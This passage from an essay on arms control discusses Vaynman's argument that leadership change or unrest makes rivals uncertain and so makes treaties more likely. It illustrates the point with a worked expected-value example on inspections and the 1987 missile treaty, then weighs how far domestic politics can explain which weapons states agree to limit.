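All six features describe the weapon or the rule, but whether a weapon can be controlled might depend mainly on who governs and what their rivals think of them. Vaynman (2026) argues that upheaval inside a country, such as a new leader or widespread unrest, can make arms control more likely because rivals become unsure what that country now wants.

The book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. It describes two ways uncertainty leads to agreements. States that trust each other can rely on an informal understanding, but when one becomes less predictable, they hedge by writing the understanding down and adding light monitoring. States that expect each other to cheat make no agreement, but if one of them changes, its rival may risk a deal, though only with intrusive inspections.

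An example with invented numbers shows how the second path works. Suppose a state gains 1 from a deal if its rival is honest and loses 3 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 0.2, but their expense and the secrets they expose subtract 0.35 whether or not the rival cheats. If the rival cheats with probability p, the deal's expected value to the state is 1 − 4p without inspections and 0.65 − 1.2p with them.

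| Chance that the rival cheats | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.05 |
| 90% | −2.60 | −0.43 |

A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat should refuse any deal. If upheaval lowers that estimate to 50 per cent, a deal with inspections becomes marginally worthwhile, even though the state still has no reason to trust its rival.

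The opening chapter of *Enemies in Agreement* again uses the 1987 missile treaty as its main example. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers tried to work out what President Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, meant for American policy. In September 1987, at a meeting with Reagan in a Miami hotel, American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides agree. This directly challenges Gray, who would have expected agreement only after the hostility had gone.

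Politics can explain why an agreement came in 1987 and not in 1983, but it explains less about which weapons states agreed to limit. The same two governments that eliminated medium-range missiles failed in those years to limit anti-satellite weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but could not limit armies or aircraft. Morrow's results also suggest that what an agreement covers matters a great deal. The gap in compliance between chemical weapons and the treatment of civilians was larger than the differences linked to a state's type of government or its relative power.

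Vaynman's theory is also about when states sign agreements and how closely they monitor them, while the table shows whether restraint lasted. A change of leadership may make a treaty possible on a weapon that is hard to control, but the treaty may still collapse in the first serious war.
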